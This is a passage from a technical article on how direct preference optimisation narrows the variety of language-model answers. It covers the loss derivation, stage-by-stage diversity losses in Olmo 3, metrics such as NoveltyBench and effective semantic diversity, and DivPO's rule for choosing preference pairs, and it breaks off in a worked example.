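# Choosing and Weighting Preference Pairs to Keep Response Variety in Direct Preference Optimisation

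## How DPO works and why it narrows a model's answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, a better one and a worse one, and training makes the better response more likely relative to the worse. Models trained this way tend to give better but less varied answers. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, asked Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, to invent a monster and a short backstory for a game set underground. All ten replies described a translucent child spirit, with names like Hollow Echo and Glimmerwraith, and every backstory involved a lost child. Any of the ten would be acceptable alone, but together they give a user who wants ideas to choose from only one idea.

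Researchers call this narrowing diversity collapse, or mode collapse. It does little harm when a question has a single right answer, but a good deal of harm in fiction, brainstorming and generating synthetic training data. Since 2025, several groups have tried to counter it within DPO by changing which response pairs the model trains on or how much each pair counts.

### From comparisons to a loss

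A *base model* is a language model that has only been pretrained to continue text from a very large corpus. An *instruct model* is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions. Samuel and colleagues compared the two versions of three open models on a benchmark that counts the meaningfully different answers among repeated samples. The count was lower for every instruct version, falling from 8.8 to 2.6 for Qwen3-4B, from 8.2 to 5.6 for OLMo-3-7B, and from 8.8 to 5.2 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. However, Qwen's base version followed instructions too poorly for its variety to be useful as it stands. It satisfied 35 per cent of the prompts in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check (such as a required length or format), against 82 per cent for the instruct version.

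The further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Comparisons come next, partly because people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an expert answer. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compare pairs of responses and developers fit a *reward model* to their verdicts, that is, a model that gives a response a numerical quality score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to verdicts. For a prompt $x$ it gives the probability that response $y_w$ beats response $y_l$ as

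$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a reward gap of 0.2 means that the better one wins 55 per cent of comparisons.

RLHF does not maximise reward alone. The *policy* $\pi$, the model in training, also pays for moving away from the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before this stage:

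$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and $\beta$ sets how heavily differences are penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the term in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It is meant to keep the policy near the kind of response the reward model was trained on, because the reward model is accurate only there, and to keep answers varied, so that the policy does not collapse onto a single high-scoring one.

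Their contribution was a route to the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The objective above has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

or, for short, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \exp(r/\beta)$. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The probability of a labeller's verdict now depends on the policy and the reference model alone, and fitting the policy to the verdicts by maximum likelihood means minimising the DPO loss:

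$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ form a *preference pair*. The log ratio $h(y)$ measures how far the policy has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference model. The margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log ratios, and it stands in for the reward gap. The function $\sigma$ turns the margin into the probability of the recorded preference, and the negative logarithm gives a low probability a high loss. Before the first training step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

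A training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighting both changes by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This weight starts at 0.5, rises if the policy ranks the pair incorrectly, and falls as the margin in favour of the chosen response grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

### Two answers at the optimum

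The formula for $\pi^*$ shows how small differences in reward become large differences in probability. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's. Let $\beta$ be 0.1. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this value in all its experiments with DivPO, a diversity-aware variant of DPO. The reward difference multiplies A's probability relative to B's by $e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2 \approx 7.39$. The unnormalised weights are then $0.6 \times 7.39 = 4.43$ and 0.4, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.08. A reward difference of 0.2 means that labellers prefer A in about 55% of comparisons, but the resulting model gives A about 92% of the time.

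The probabilities of the two answers depend heavily on $\beta$. With the same reward gap, they are 0.65 and 0.35 at $\beta = 1$, but 0.99 and 0.01 at $\beta = 0.05$. A high $\beta$ therefore protects variety, but it also keeps the policy close to a reference model whose answers people like less, which is why Lanchantin and colleagues do not regard raising $\beta$ as a remedy without drawbacks.

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential factor is the same for both answers and cancels, so the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The optimum therefore keeps the reference model's imbalance even when the answers are equally good. If SFT had left the reference model at 0.95 and 0.05, DPO with equal rewards would keep those probabilities, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the rare answer would need a reward advantage of 0.29 to become as likely as the common one.

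The 0.92 in the example assumes that the dataset includes B's wins as well as A's, which is not true of many pipelines. If A wins 55 comparisons in 100, a faithful dataset also contains 45 pairs in which B is the chosen response, and these pairs hold the margin at 0.2. A pipeline that scores both answers with a reward model and always labels the higher-scoring one as chosen produces no such pairs. The loss then has no minimum at any finite margin, because $-\log\sigma$ keeps falling as the margin grows. When the policy reaches 0.92 and 0.08, the loss on the pair has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.60, and the weight on the next step only from 0.50 to 0.45. With these labels, largely the learning rate and the number of training steps determine where the narrowing stops. The labels also omit the size of the reward gap, which might have shown that A and B are nearly as good as each other.

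### What the pairs leave out

In the original recipe, people compared two sampled responses. Many later pipelines sample a larger *candidate pool* for each prompt, score each response with a reward model, and take the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this best-against-worst pairing as the common approach, with best-against-random as one alternative. Best-against-worst pairing is attractive because its wide reward margin makes the label unlikely to be wrong.

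Suppose a pool contains eight jokes about coffee. Five are variants of one pun, the best of which scores 0.90. Two are original and score 0.88 and 0.87, and one makes no sense and scores 0.20. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest matches the best pun with the nonsensical joke. The two original jokes are left out of training, though a slightly different reward model might have scored them above the pun. Over thousands of prompts, the chosen responses come to share whatever features earn a slightly higher reward.

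The DPO gradient has a term for the chosen response and one for the rejected response, but none for any other response. The probabilities of responses outside the pairs still change, because all responses share the same parameters and their probabilities must sum to one, but the loss does not directly control how they change. The loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. The probability that both lose then moves to responses outside the pair.

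*Offline* DPO, where the dataset is complete before training starts, puts a hard limit on what a model can learn about variety. The loss compares pairs of responses rather than whole sets, so, as Samuel and colleagues point out, any signal in favour of variety has to come from how the pairs are made. The pool of candidate responses also limits what the pairs can teach. If the monster is a child spirit in all ten sampled responses, no rule for picking two of them can teach the model that it might be something else. For this reason, their method, ReDiPO, draws some of its candidates from the base model.

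*Online* training, which samples new responses from the model as it trains, does not solve the problem and may make it worse, because a model whose answers have narrowed then trains on its own narrower responses. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model invented characters, counting distinct first names as a share of valid outputs. The share was 23 per cent after offline DPO and 12 per cent after online DPO.

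### Proposed causes

The simplest explanation is reward maximisation. Without a KL term, a policy that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response is optimal. This holds even when several responses tie for the highest score, because the policy earns the same reward whether it gives one of them or all of them. Lanchantin and colleagues start from this point. It explains why the objective permits collapse, but when responses tie, it does not explain why training should produce it.

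The KL term only weakly prevents this because of its direction. RLHF and DPO use the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own responses, so a response that the policy has stopped giving contributes nothing. In the example with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a policy that always gives A has a reverse KL divergence of $\log(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$, which lowers the objective by 0.05 at $\beta = 0.1$. If A's reward is 0.2 and B's is 0, the objective is 0.120 for a policy that stays at the reference, 0.149 for one that abandons B, and 0.158 at the optimum, so total collapse is almost as good as the best available policy. The *forward* KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses and would be infinite for a policy that never gives B. Some proposed remedies change the KL term rather than the preference pairs.

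Annotators may be part of the cause too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare answers systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias and trace to findings in psychology: people like what they have met before, and they take text that reads easily to be truer and better. Their model writes the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

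where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real usefulness of the response, the base model's log-probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. Inserting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta.$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which sharpens the reference distribution as a lower sampling temperature would. When two answers are equally useful, the more typical one gains probability relative to the other. With $\alpha = \beta$, and so $\gamma = 2$, the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. This sharpening explains why tied answers should collapse towards the most conventional one, which reward maximisation alone does not explain.

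*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of responses from the dataset, each pair answering the same prompt and having the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, the response that was more probable under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

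That is good evidence that $\alpha$ is positive in this dataset and weaker evidence about how much collapse it causes. Of two equally correct responses, the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful, and the fit would count the preference for clarity as bias. The estimates also come from per-token log-probabilities and one particular rating scale, so they cannot be substituted directly into $\gamma$. The derivation also treats the base model and the reference model as the same, whereas the reference model in DPO has normally been through SFT. The paper presents the bias as more fundamental than any defect of the algorithm because it would remain even with a perfect reward model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collecting more preference data does not remove it. But the effect of the bias depends on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$, so a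 modest bias does serious damage only when $\beta$ is small.

### Diversity through the stages of Olmo 3

Kirk and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that RLHF reduces variety, both among the answers to one prompt and across prompts. Their finding left open how much each stage of post-training contributes, and few developers release the intermediate models that an answer requires. The makers of Olmo 3, an open family of models, did release them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed 13 of its checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, along three lines that start from the same base model:

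- *Think* learned in SFT from about 2.3 million reasoning traces, which came from only two teacher models, and then went through DPO and reinforcement learning (RL).
- *Instruct* went through the same sequence with different data. Its SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT and used about 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources, without reasoning traces.
- *RL-Zero* went from the base model straight to reinforcement learning, with no SFT and no DPO.

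The researchers drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value, and removed the reasoning traces before measuring diversity. Of their four measures, one tracks wording, one tracks contradictions between outputs, and two track meaning. The figures below use the average distance in meaning between outputs for the same prompt. They give the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over all tasks.

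| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

DPO cut Instruct's diversity by 23 points and Think's by 4. That was more than a third of the diversity Instruct still had before DPO, and about a tenth of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's responses varied so little after SFT that the chosen and rejected responses were both close to its typical answer, which left DPO little contrast to learn from. They add that the gradient is proportional to the implicit reward gap, which is not quite right, since the weight in the DPO gradient falls as that gap grows. Their explanation can still hold, because two nearly identical responses produce gradients that nearly cancel. But it remains an interpretation, as does their view that the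 breadth of the SFT data determines where diversity is lost. The two model lines differ in more than breadth, and one of them starts from the other.

Answers became less varied in meaning but not in wording. On story prompts, the measure of distinct wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the loss is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also makes fewer different mistakes. To separate this part from the rest, the researchers measured diversity again among correct outputs only. They estimate that narrowing among correct answers accounts for 83 per cent of the loss on IFEval, 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics and under 10 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Even on tasks where answers are either right or wrong, narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling several answers.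 Taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56 to 80 per cent, but raised Think's only from 93.0 to 93.4 per cent.

RL-Zero shows that a model can keep nearly all its variety through post-training, but it is not a solution. Its versions solved 50 to 61 per cent of the GSM8K problems, and judges preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, compared with 97 per cent for Think and Instruct.

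Sampling settings do not explain the losses. Lowering the base model's temperature from the recommended 1.0 to the 0.6 used in the experiment reduced its diversity by 11 per cent, far less than the 62 per cent that Think lost in SFT. Diversity also did not return when the researchers made Think answer without its reasoning step. Raising the temperature may not help much either. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompted to choose evenly among options, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls. On some prompts, the log-probability gap between options exceeded 14, or odds of about a million to one, which is too large to overcome with any temperature that a commercial interface allows.

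Studies disagree on which training stage reduces diversity most, and the Olmo results suggest that it depends on the model line. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, produced answers with only one meaning. Olmo's Instruct line shows a similar pattern on the same benchmark, losing 8 per cent of its diversity at SFT and 48 per cent at DPO. The Think line shows the reverse, with losses of 66 per cent at SFT and 13 per cent at DPO. Collapse is also not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that some models, on some datasets, vary more than the data they should match.

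The averages also hide differences between tasks that matter for any attempt to repair DPO. Within the Instruct line, DPO reduced variety more than SFT did on six of the 15 tasks, including two of the three summarisation sets and two of the three mathematics sets. On the open-ended tasks, where users have most to gain from variety, SFT caused most of the loss: 49 points against DPO's 9 on stories, 65 against 11 on contested values, and 61 against 2 on a collection of real user requests. Better preference pairs can prevent the 9-point loss on stories, but they can recover some of the 49 points only if they contain answers that the model had mostly stopped giving before DPO began.

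## How variety is scored and measured

Diversity-aware DPO requires measuring variety at two points. Before training, whoever builds the preference pairs scores each response in a candidate pool to decide which should be the chosen response. After training, an evaluator measures whole sets of responses to decide whether the new model varies more than the old one. Building pairs with a score that rises with length trains the model to write longer answers, while using such a score for evaluation leads the evaluator to mistake longer answers for more varied ones.

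### Scoring one response

The cheapest score comes from the model's own probabilities. Lanchantin and colleagues reason that a response with a high probability is likely to turn up again, and so they score diversity as

$$D_{\text{prob}}(y) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before token $t$. The score needs no other responses for comparison. It also suits the purpose of DivPO, which is to make good responses about equally likely, because it picks out the ones that are still unlikely.

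The weakness of the whole-response score is that adding tokens never lowers it, because each token contributes a term that is zero or positive. Dividing by $T$ gives the per-token average and removes this effect. Lanchantin and colleagues used the whole-response score where every answer was a list of five words, and the per-token score for their invented characters. Samuel and colleagues used the per-token score when they re-implemented DivPO.

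Neither version distinguishes unusual ideas from unusual wording. Suppose 90 per cent of a model's monsters are child ghosts, spread evenly over a million wordings, and one in a thousand is a giant mole, always described in the same sentence. Each ghost response then has a probability of $9 \times 10^{-7}$ and a diversity score of 13.9, while the mole scores only 6.9, even though it is the rarer idea. Misspellings and nonsense are improbable too, so the score is safe to use only on responses that have passed a quality check.

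Inverse word frequency compares a response with its pool instead. If $c_Y(w)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the pool $Y$, and $|y|$ is the number of words in the response, the score is

$$D_{\text{freq}}(y) = \left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{w \in y} c_Y(w)\right]^{-1}.$$

A response scores high if the other responses rarely use its words. For the invented characters, Lanchantin and colleagues picked one attribute at random (name, city or occupation) and counted only that, which works well because a name is either the same or different. In prose, synonyms count as different words, and very common words such as "the" make up much of the average.

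A third option is to use a language model as a judge. Lanchantin and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B a numbered list of responses and asked for the index of the most unique one, then used a similar prompt for the least unique. The judge returns a pick but no score, so we can't tell how close the runner-up was. The prompt's criteria were unique words, word rarity and phrase structure, which mostly concern wording, although a different prompt could include ideas. This method also needs the most compute of the three, since every pool requires calls to a very large model.

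Marginal diversity, the score in ReDiPO, compares meanings. An embedding model $E$ turns each response into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for identical ones. The score is one minus the similarity to the nearest other response:

$$D_{\text{marg}}(y_i) = 1 - \max_{j \neq i}\, \cos\big(E(y_i), E(y_j)\big).$$

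Samuel and colleagues embed the response without its prompt, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

These scores can disagree on even a tiny pool. Take four answers to a request for a cave monster:

- A: "The glowing ghost of a lost child"
- B: "The glowing ghost of a lost child, who wanders the caves at night and weeps for its mother"
- C: "The luminescent revenant of a mislaid infant"
- D: "The giant mole that steals voices"

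The word-frequency scores below follow from the words themselves. The probabilities and similarities are invented but plausible, and each word counts as one token.

| Response | Whole log-probability score | Per-token score | Inverse word frequency | Marginal diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| B | 27 | 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| C | 21 | 3.0 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| D | 15 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

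The whole-response score is highest for B, which is the usual ghost at greater length, and the per-token score is highest for C, which is the usual ghost in rarer words. The mole ranks first by both word frequency and marginal diversity, although B is a close second by word frequency. A preference pair with C chosen over A would teach the model to use rarer words while still writing about a ghost.

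One weakness of marginal diversity is that it depends only on a response's nearest neighbour, so one near-copy lowers the score as much as a dozen would. If a fifth response is another mole, with a similarity of 0.95 to the first, both moles score 0.05, below every ghost, although ghosts still outnumber moles three to two. For the same reason, two responses that are each other's nearest neighbours always tie, as A and B do here. Adding responses to a pool can lower the scores of those already there but never raise them, so scores from pools of different sizes are not comparable. An answer that ignores the question may well rank as the most diverse, so ReDiPO removes unsafe and low-scoring responses before it computes diversity.

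Lanchantin and colleagues compared their three scores on a task that asks for five words to use in a story with a given title. Training on pairs picked by probability raised the number of unique words by 35 per cent over the starting model, compared with 16 per cent for word frequency and 2 per cent for the judge. All three trained models also had a higher reward than the starting model. Word frequency is the closest of the three scores to what the metric counts, so it is surprising that it came second. The result is good evidence for the probability score on that task, but probably weaker evidence for stories, because five-word lists leave almost no room for rephrasing, which the probability score handles badly.

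### Measuring a set of responses

To judge a trained model, evaluators sample $N$ responses to each test prompt, compute one number for each set, and average over prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues use three such measures. *Unique 1-grams* is the number of different words in the set. The *compression ratio* is the size of the combined responses after gzip compression divided by their original size. Gzip replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier occurrences, so repetitive sets shrink more, and a higher ratio means more variety. However, gzip looks back only about 32 kilobytes, so in a large set of long answers it misses repetitions further apart than that.

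Their third measure is *entropy*, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability:

$$H(x) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \pi(y_i \mid x).$$

In the earlier example with two answers, training that moves the probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.92 and 0.08 lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.28. The approximation on the right is the average of the whole-response score $D_{\text{prob}}$ over the samples, so it has the same bias towards length. It is also weak evidence for a method that builds its pairs from probabilities, because it measures the quantity that the pairs were meant to raise. A metric unlike the pair score gives stronger evidence. For example, Samuel and colleagues select pairs by embedding distance and test the model with NoveltyBench.

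Answer length distorts unique-word counts and ratios in opposite directions. Suppose one model answers "Child ghost" and "Infant spirit", while another answers "The ghost of a lost child weeps in the caves" and "The ghost of a lost child wanders in the dark caves". Each model has offered one idea twice. The short answers contain 4 unique words and the long ones 11, so the count makes the second model look nearly three times as varied. Dividing by the total number of words reverses the ranking, giving 4/4 (1.00) for the first model and 11/21 (0.52) for the second. The gzip ratio also tends to favour short answers, because longer texts contain more strings that have occurred before.

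On general instructions, Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO cut the number of unique words per set from 1,393 to 995, a fall of 29 per cent. But the average answer also became 28 per cent shorter, so the unique-word count alone cannot establish that the answers became less varied. The other two measures are stronger evidence. The compression ratio fell from 0.250 to 0.189, although shorter answers should have raised it, and entropy fell by 60 per cent, far more than the change in length would explain.

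The number of samples distorts shares in much the same way. If a model has five equally likely answers, ten samples contain about 4.5 of them on average, a share of 0.45, while a hundred samples contain all five, a share of 0.05. The probability that two random samples differ is 0.8 for this model however many samples the evaluator draws.

### Counting different answers with NoveltyBench

None of these measures can identify an infant spirit and a child ghost as the same monster. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that counts different answers instead of different words. Its prompts include a curated set, written to invite varied answers, and a set filtered from real user queries. Samuel and colleagues use the curated set, which has 100 prompts in four groups: random choices, factual questions with many right answers, creative writing and matters of opinion.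 In one prompt, the model has to roll an imaginary 20-sided die.

The main metric, distinct_k, sorts $k$ responses to a prompt into groups of equivalent answers and counts the groups. Ten differently worded responses about a ghost should score 1, and ten responses about different monsters should score 10. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), the NoveltyBench team labelled 1,100 pairs of responses from a wide range of models for equivalence. A classifier trained on such labels then classifies new pairs, which makes the metric practical to run on every trained model.

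The classifier can also make errors that word counts do not. It labels each pair of answers separately, so its labels may conflict when the whole set is grouped. For example, it may label a ghost equivalent to a spirit and the spirit equivalent to a talking mist, but not the ghost equivalent to the mist. The number of groups then depends on how the procedure resolves the conflict. A systematic error, such as treating every change of character name as a new answer, would inflate every model's score, possibly by different amounts.

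Even a perfect classifier would leave a few traps in reading the number:

- The ceiling depends on the prompt. Ten rolls of a fair 20-sided die show 8.0 different numbers on average, so a model that scored 10 every time would not be rolling fairly. Ten tosses of a coin can never score more than 2.
- The count ignores balance. Ten responses split 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 give the same score of 5 as an even split, although a user of the first model mostly sees one answer. Entropy over the groups does separate them, at 1.23 against 1.61.
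- The count ignores quality. Ten different pieces of nonsense score 10.

NoveltyBench measures quality separately, using a simple model of a user. After each response, the user asks for another with probability $p$, called patience, and otherwise stops, so the chance of seeing response $i$ is $p^{\,i-1}$. At a patience of 0.8, the user reaches the fifth response 41 per cent of the time, so good answers count for more when they come early.

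Zhang and colleagues used these tools to test 20 leading models of early 2025 and found much less variety than among human writers. Larger models often varied less than smaller ones in the same family. Samuel and colleagues report distinct_k alone and leave quality to other benchmarks. This is reasonable, but no single number in their results measures how many *good* different answers a user would get.

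### Effective semantic diversity

A metric that does supply such a number comes from Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They argue that random tokens are as varied as text can be and no use to anyone, so a metric should count only outputs above some bar of quality. For $K$ outputs $g$, a validity function $V$ that marks acceptable ones with 1, and a function $S$ that gives an output's meaning, *effective semantic diversity* is

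$$\text{Div} = \frac{\big|\{\,S(g) : V(g) = 1\,\}\big|}{K},$$

the number of different meanings among valid outputs, divided by the number of all outputs. If 8 of 32 outputs are valid and all 8 differ, the score is 0.25. If 28 are valid and fall into 14 meanings, it is 0.44, although the valid outputs now repeat each other.

Most of the study uses computer programs, because their behaviour can be checked automatically, without a language model as judge. Shypula and colleagues adapted 108 competition problems by removing the task. The prompt gives only the form of the input, an example and a function name, and leaves open what the program should compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something on every test input. This is a weak test, since a program that returns its input unchanged would pass. Two programs count as having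 the same meaning if they give the same outputs on all test inputs.

For prose, the researchers used 100 story prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the stories' quality and similarity from 0 to 1. The distance between two stories is the product of their quality scores and their dissimilarity, so a low-quality story adds little to the variety score, however different it is from the others. The researchers tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Tülu, an open model family built on Llama that has separate checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

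On both tasks the preference-tuned models came out well ahead of their base models, by 1.3 standard deviations on code and 1.5 on stories. Without the quality bar, embedding distances between programs and the judge's ratings of stories both put the base models first. The averages that the paper gives for one model, prompted without examples, show how the ranking turns over (all figures are multiplied by 100):

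| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Story quality | Dissimilarity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 70 | 9.9 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 59 | 60 | 19.8 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 89 | 31 | 18.1 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning (PPO) | 91 | 25 | 19.0 |
| Meta's own instruct version | 37 | 48 | 6.0 |

Tülu's stories become more alike at every stage, but the number of good ones rises so much that effective diversity nearly doubles. An earlier workshop version by Shypula and colleagues attributed the gain to more good outputs, not to more variety among them. They tested this on code by comparing only valid programs, and found that the output of preference-tuned models was more repetitive than that of SFT models by 1.3 standard deviations.

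The advantage over base models does not hold in every case, as the last row of the table shows. Meta's instruct versions of Llama 3.1 scored below their base models on stories at both sizes and with all three styles of prompt. The advantage over SFT is even weaker. On code, the difference between SFT and DPO was not statistically significant. On stories, the paper reports a clear win for DPO, but its listed averages do not support this. Over the 12 matched comparisons between Tülu models, SFT and DPO both average 16.9, and DPO leads in six. A further test on ten creative-writing prompts also found no significant difference.

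The code results also need caution because the paper gives two conflicting rules for scoring a pair of programs when only one of them runs. The main formula counts the pair as different, whereas the appendix gives it zero. The published averages fit the main formula, since the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scores 16.0 with only 11.9 per cent of its programs valid, which would be impossible if only valid programs counted. With this formula, a model that wrote the same program 32 times and broke half the copies would score 0.52. Raising the share of valid programs from 12 towards 50 per cent lifts the score even if variety does not change. The story results do not have this problem, because their formula multiplies the two quality scores.

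Preference training therefore reduces variety among good answers, but a preference-tuned model may still give more answers that are both good and different than a base model does from the same number of samples. The invented characters in the study by Lanchantin and colleagues show the same reversal. Distinct first names made up 30 per cent of valid outputs for the original instruct model and 23 per cent after offline DPO. But only 46 per cent of the instruct model's 10,000 outputs were valid, against 99 per cent after offline DPO, so the instruct model produced about 1,390 different usable names and the offline DPO model about 2,280. Online DPO reduced variety on both measures, with about 1,160 names.

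The comparison with a base model matters little for methods that try to repair DPO, because these methods start from models that already answer well. Under the story formula, a model whose stories average 0.9 in quality can raise its effective diversity by at most a factor of $1/0.9^2 = 1.23$ by writing better stories, and losing a fifth of the dissimilarity between its stories cancels that gain. The closer quality is to its limit, the more closely effective diversity follows plain diversity.

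## DivPO's rule for choosing a pair

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) uses the reward to shortlist good responses and poor ones, then uses a diversity score to pick one from each shortlist. The chosen response is the most unusual of the good ones, and the rejected response is the most typical of the poor ones. Best-against-worst pairing, by contrast, selects both responses by reward alone. DivPO leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

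### The algorithm

Lanchantin and colleagues build one preference pair for each training prompt $x$:

1. The model samples $N$ responses.
2. A reward model gives each response $y_i$ a score $s_i$.
3. The scores admit responses to a chosen set $Y_c$ and a rejected set $Y_r$. The reward threshold $\rho$ is the share of the pool's reward range that each set covers, measured from the top for the first and from the bottom for the second:

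$$Y_c = \{\,y_i : s_i \ge s_{\max} - \rho\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min})\,\}, \qquad Y_r = \{\,y_i : s_i \le s_{\min} + \rho\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min})\,\}.$$

4. The diversity score $D$ picks the most diverse member of the first set and the least diverse member of the second:

$$y_w = \arg\max_{y \in Y_c} D(y, Y_c), \qquad y_l = \arg\min_{y \in Y_r} D(y, Y_r).$$

5. The pair $(y_w, y_l)$ joins the dataset, and the model trains on it with the ordinary DPO loss.

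When $\rho = 0$ and there are no ties, each set holds a single response, so the rule pairs the best response with the worst. $D$ can be any of the diversity scores described earlier.

The score compares a response only with others in its own set, not the whole pool. This doesn't affect the probability score, but it can affect the word-frequency score. Suppose ghost stories are the model's most common idea and fill the poor set, but only one reaches the good set. That one counts as unusual there, and training then makes ghost stories more common.

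DivPO uses diversity only to choose which two responses to train on. A winner gets the same weight whether it is slightly rarer than the runner-up or a thousand times rarer. The rule also discards most of the sampled responses. For the five-word story lists, Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 100 responses per prompt and trained on two.

### One pool, three pairs

Suppose a prompt has a pool of six responses, with the per-token probability score as the measure of diversity.

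| Response | Reward | Per-token log-probability | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.88 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.80 | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| D | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.55 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| F | 0.50 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The rewards span 0.40, so a threshold of 0.05 admits responses within 0.02 of the highest or lowest reward, and a threshold of 0.25 admits those within 0.10. Both ranges include responses exactly on the boundary.

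| ρ | Chosen set | Rejected set | Pair | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | F | A over F | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | A, B | F | B over F | 0.38 |
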